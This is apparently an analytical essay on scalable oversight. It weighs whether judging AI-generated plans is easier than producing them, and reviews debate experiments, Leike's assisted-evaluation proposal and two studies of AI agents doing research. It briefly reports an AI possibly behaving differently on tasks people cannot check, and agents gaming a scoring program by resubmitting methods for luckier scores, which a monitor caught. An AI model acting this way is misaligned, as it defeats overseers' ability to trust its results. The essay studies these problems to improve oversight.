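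Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such examples, so not knowing of any is weak evidence that none exist. He also mentioned juries, which often seem unable to tell which lawyer is right. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, because people would notice those. He had looked at entries to a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once they were explained.

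Christiano has the better case on software, because a critic can settle the argument by attacking the running program. It is much less clear that his answer applies to large plans. If a critic warns that a plan will give a company too much power in twenty years, nobody can test the warning in advance. A judge also learns less when the critic finds nothing. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in it.

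Christiano also said that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That is reasonable when the generator is fairly good. But if only one plan in ten billion is good, almost all the plans a judge accepts will be bad even if the judge catches most of the bad ones, as with a weak test suite. Steinhardt's claim about very rare plans requires a far better judge, so Christiano's defence of delegation doesn't support it.

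In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes not only that verification is easier than generation, but that it is generally easy. Wentworth doubts this even for household goods. He has often got a sore neck from a badly placed chair or screen without realising the cause at first. A commenter objected that this doesn't make it easier to design a chair than to notice its faults. Both can be right, because verification can be easier than generation and still be hard. If a cancer plan took 100,000 person-years to write and 10,000 to assess, assessing it would take a tenth of the work but would still be far too slow for a search through billions of plans.

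### Using assistants to find flaws

Leike (2023), then leading alignment research at OpenAI, made a similar case to Christiano's in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He argued that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play, and shoppers can choose a phone without being able to build one. He conceded exceptions in cryptography, but thought the claim held for academic research, including alignment research.

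He proposed extending people's judgment in levels. Level one consists of tasks that people can judge reliably by themselves. Level two consists of tasks that they can judge reliably with help from an AI assistant whose work is at level one. For example, a large program may have too many hidden bugs for a person to judge it alone, but an assistant can point to a suspected bug, and the person can check whether it is real. At level three, the assistant's work is at level two, and so on.

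Leike said that if this worked even at level two, people could get all the alignment research that has no flaws they could confirm once someone pointed them out. That would be a lot, but it depends on the assistant finding the flaws. An assistant that finds 99% of the flaws the judge misses cuts the false-accept rate by a factor of 100, which adds 6.6 bits of selection. A second assistant adds another 6.6 bits only if it misses different flaws. Leike also thought it would be hard to know when to trust an assistant, since an AI system might learn which tasks people can't check and behave differently on those.

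Leike described a way to measure whether assistance helps judges when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers take a real answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They show each judge one version, with or without the assistant, and record whether the judge finds the flaw. In an early test on summaries, judges found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a model, though Leike called the effect fairly subtle. The test can also mislead, because an assistant might recognise the style of artificial flaws without being better at finding natural ones.

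*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics sometimes hallucinate problems, which could lead a judge to reject a rare good plan. It also describes tests in which several oversight methods, including debate, all worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

### How well assisted judges do

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Ideally, each system exposes the other's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technology, such as whether people have raised safety concerns about mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Before and after reading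 the debate, the judges picked the claim they believed. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned side, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

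The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%. Based on the percentages, the group probably had 92 judges, which would put the 95% confidence interval for 57.6% at roughly 47% to 68%. If judges at this level are equally good with true and false claims, each approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.576/0.424, or 1.36, which is 0.44 bits of selection. A 33-bit search would need about 75 independent approvals to reach even odds. Longer debates might do better, and the researchers deliberately chose topics the judges knew little about.

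Debate also did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. In discussions among similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. With a diverse panel, the pattern reversed. This fits the idea that extra judges help most when they make different mistakes.

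An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller benefit on claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Both experiments may have made debate look better than it is. The single adviser in Carro and colleagues' study argued for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary AI assistant wouldn't do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that a fairer test would let people freely consult a modern model that tries to be right. In its two studies, people with extra forms of assistance did no better overall, and it reports no known published test in which human judges did better with any special method than with free consultation. So there is some evidence that assistance can correct mistaken judges, but very little that it can make them nearly as reliable as a search for rare plans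 requires.

### Research with and without a score

Two studies of AI systems doing AI research come closer to the case of large plans. Both used Claude Opus 4.8. People had to judge the results in one study, while a program could score them in the other.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing for a leading conference.

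The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but within ten hours they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, inconclusive tests. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal exists. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

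The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents needed a different approach, but mostly just added caveats and narrowed their claims. So the generator failed to make good use of the verifier's valid objections, at least without further training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could provide a signal for reinforcement learning. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

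Two papers are a small sample, and the human judges knew that an AI system had written them. The judges had also already answered the questions in their own way. Expert judgment of research is generally unreliable too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. The judges' verdicts here were at least clear, and the judges had spent months on the same questions.

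Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents problems with a measurable score. They chose ten failures, such as deception and flattering the user, for which public benchmarks exist. The agents proposed training methods for small language models, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed on each of several benchmarks, and combined the results with a geometric mean:

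score = (c₁ × c₂ × ... × c_n)^(1/n),

where cᵢ is the share of the gap closed on benchmark i. If a method closes 50%, 40% and 0% of the gaps, its ordinary average is 30% but its score is zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods mostly still worked in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Improvements from optimising for a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, so the score was reliable only because it combined several different tests.

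The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150. If 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

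The contrast between the studies supports Steinhardt's view that progress is much easier when failures can be ranked, but the studies differed in more than the score. In the scored study, picking the best of 150 methods took about seven bits of selection, so good methods can't have been very rare, and the agents could learn from every earlier result. Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced one paper per question and got the experts' verdict only at the end.

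Giving the agents 150 attempts would be expensive mainly because experts would have to judge the results. The agents spent less than half of their $3,000 budget, so model use for 150 papers would cost at most $225,000. If an expert took two days to review each paper, the reviews for one research question would take 300 working days, and the experts would have to apply the same standards throughout. Chen and colleagues avoided this expense because other people had already built the benchmarks. They warn that an unknown or very rare failure has no benchmark, so their agents would have no score to improve.
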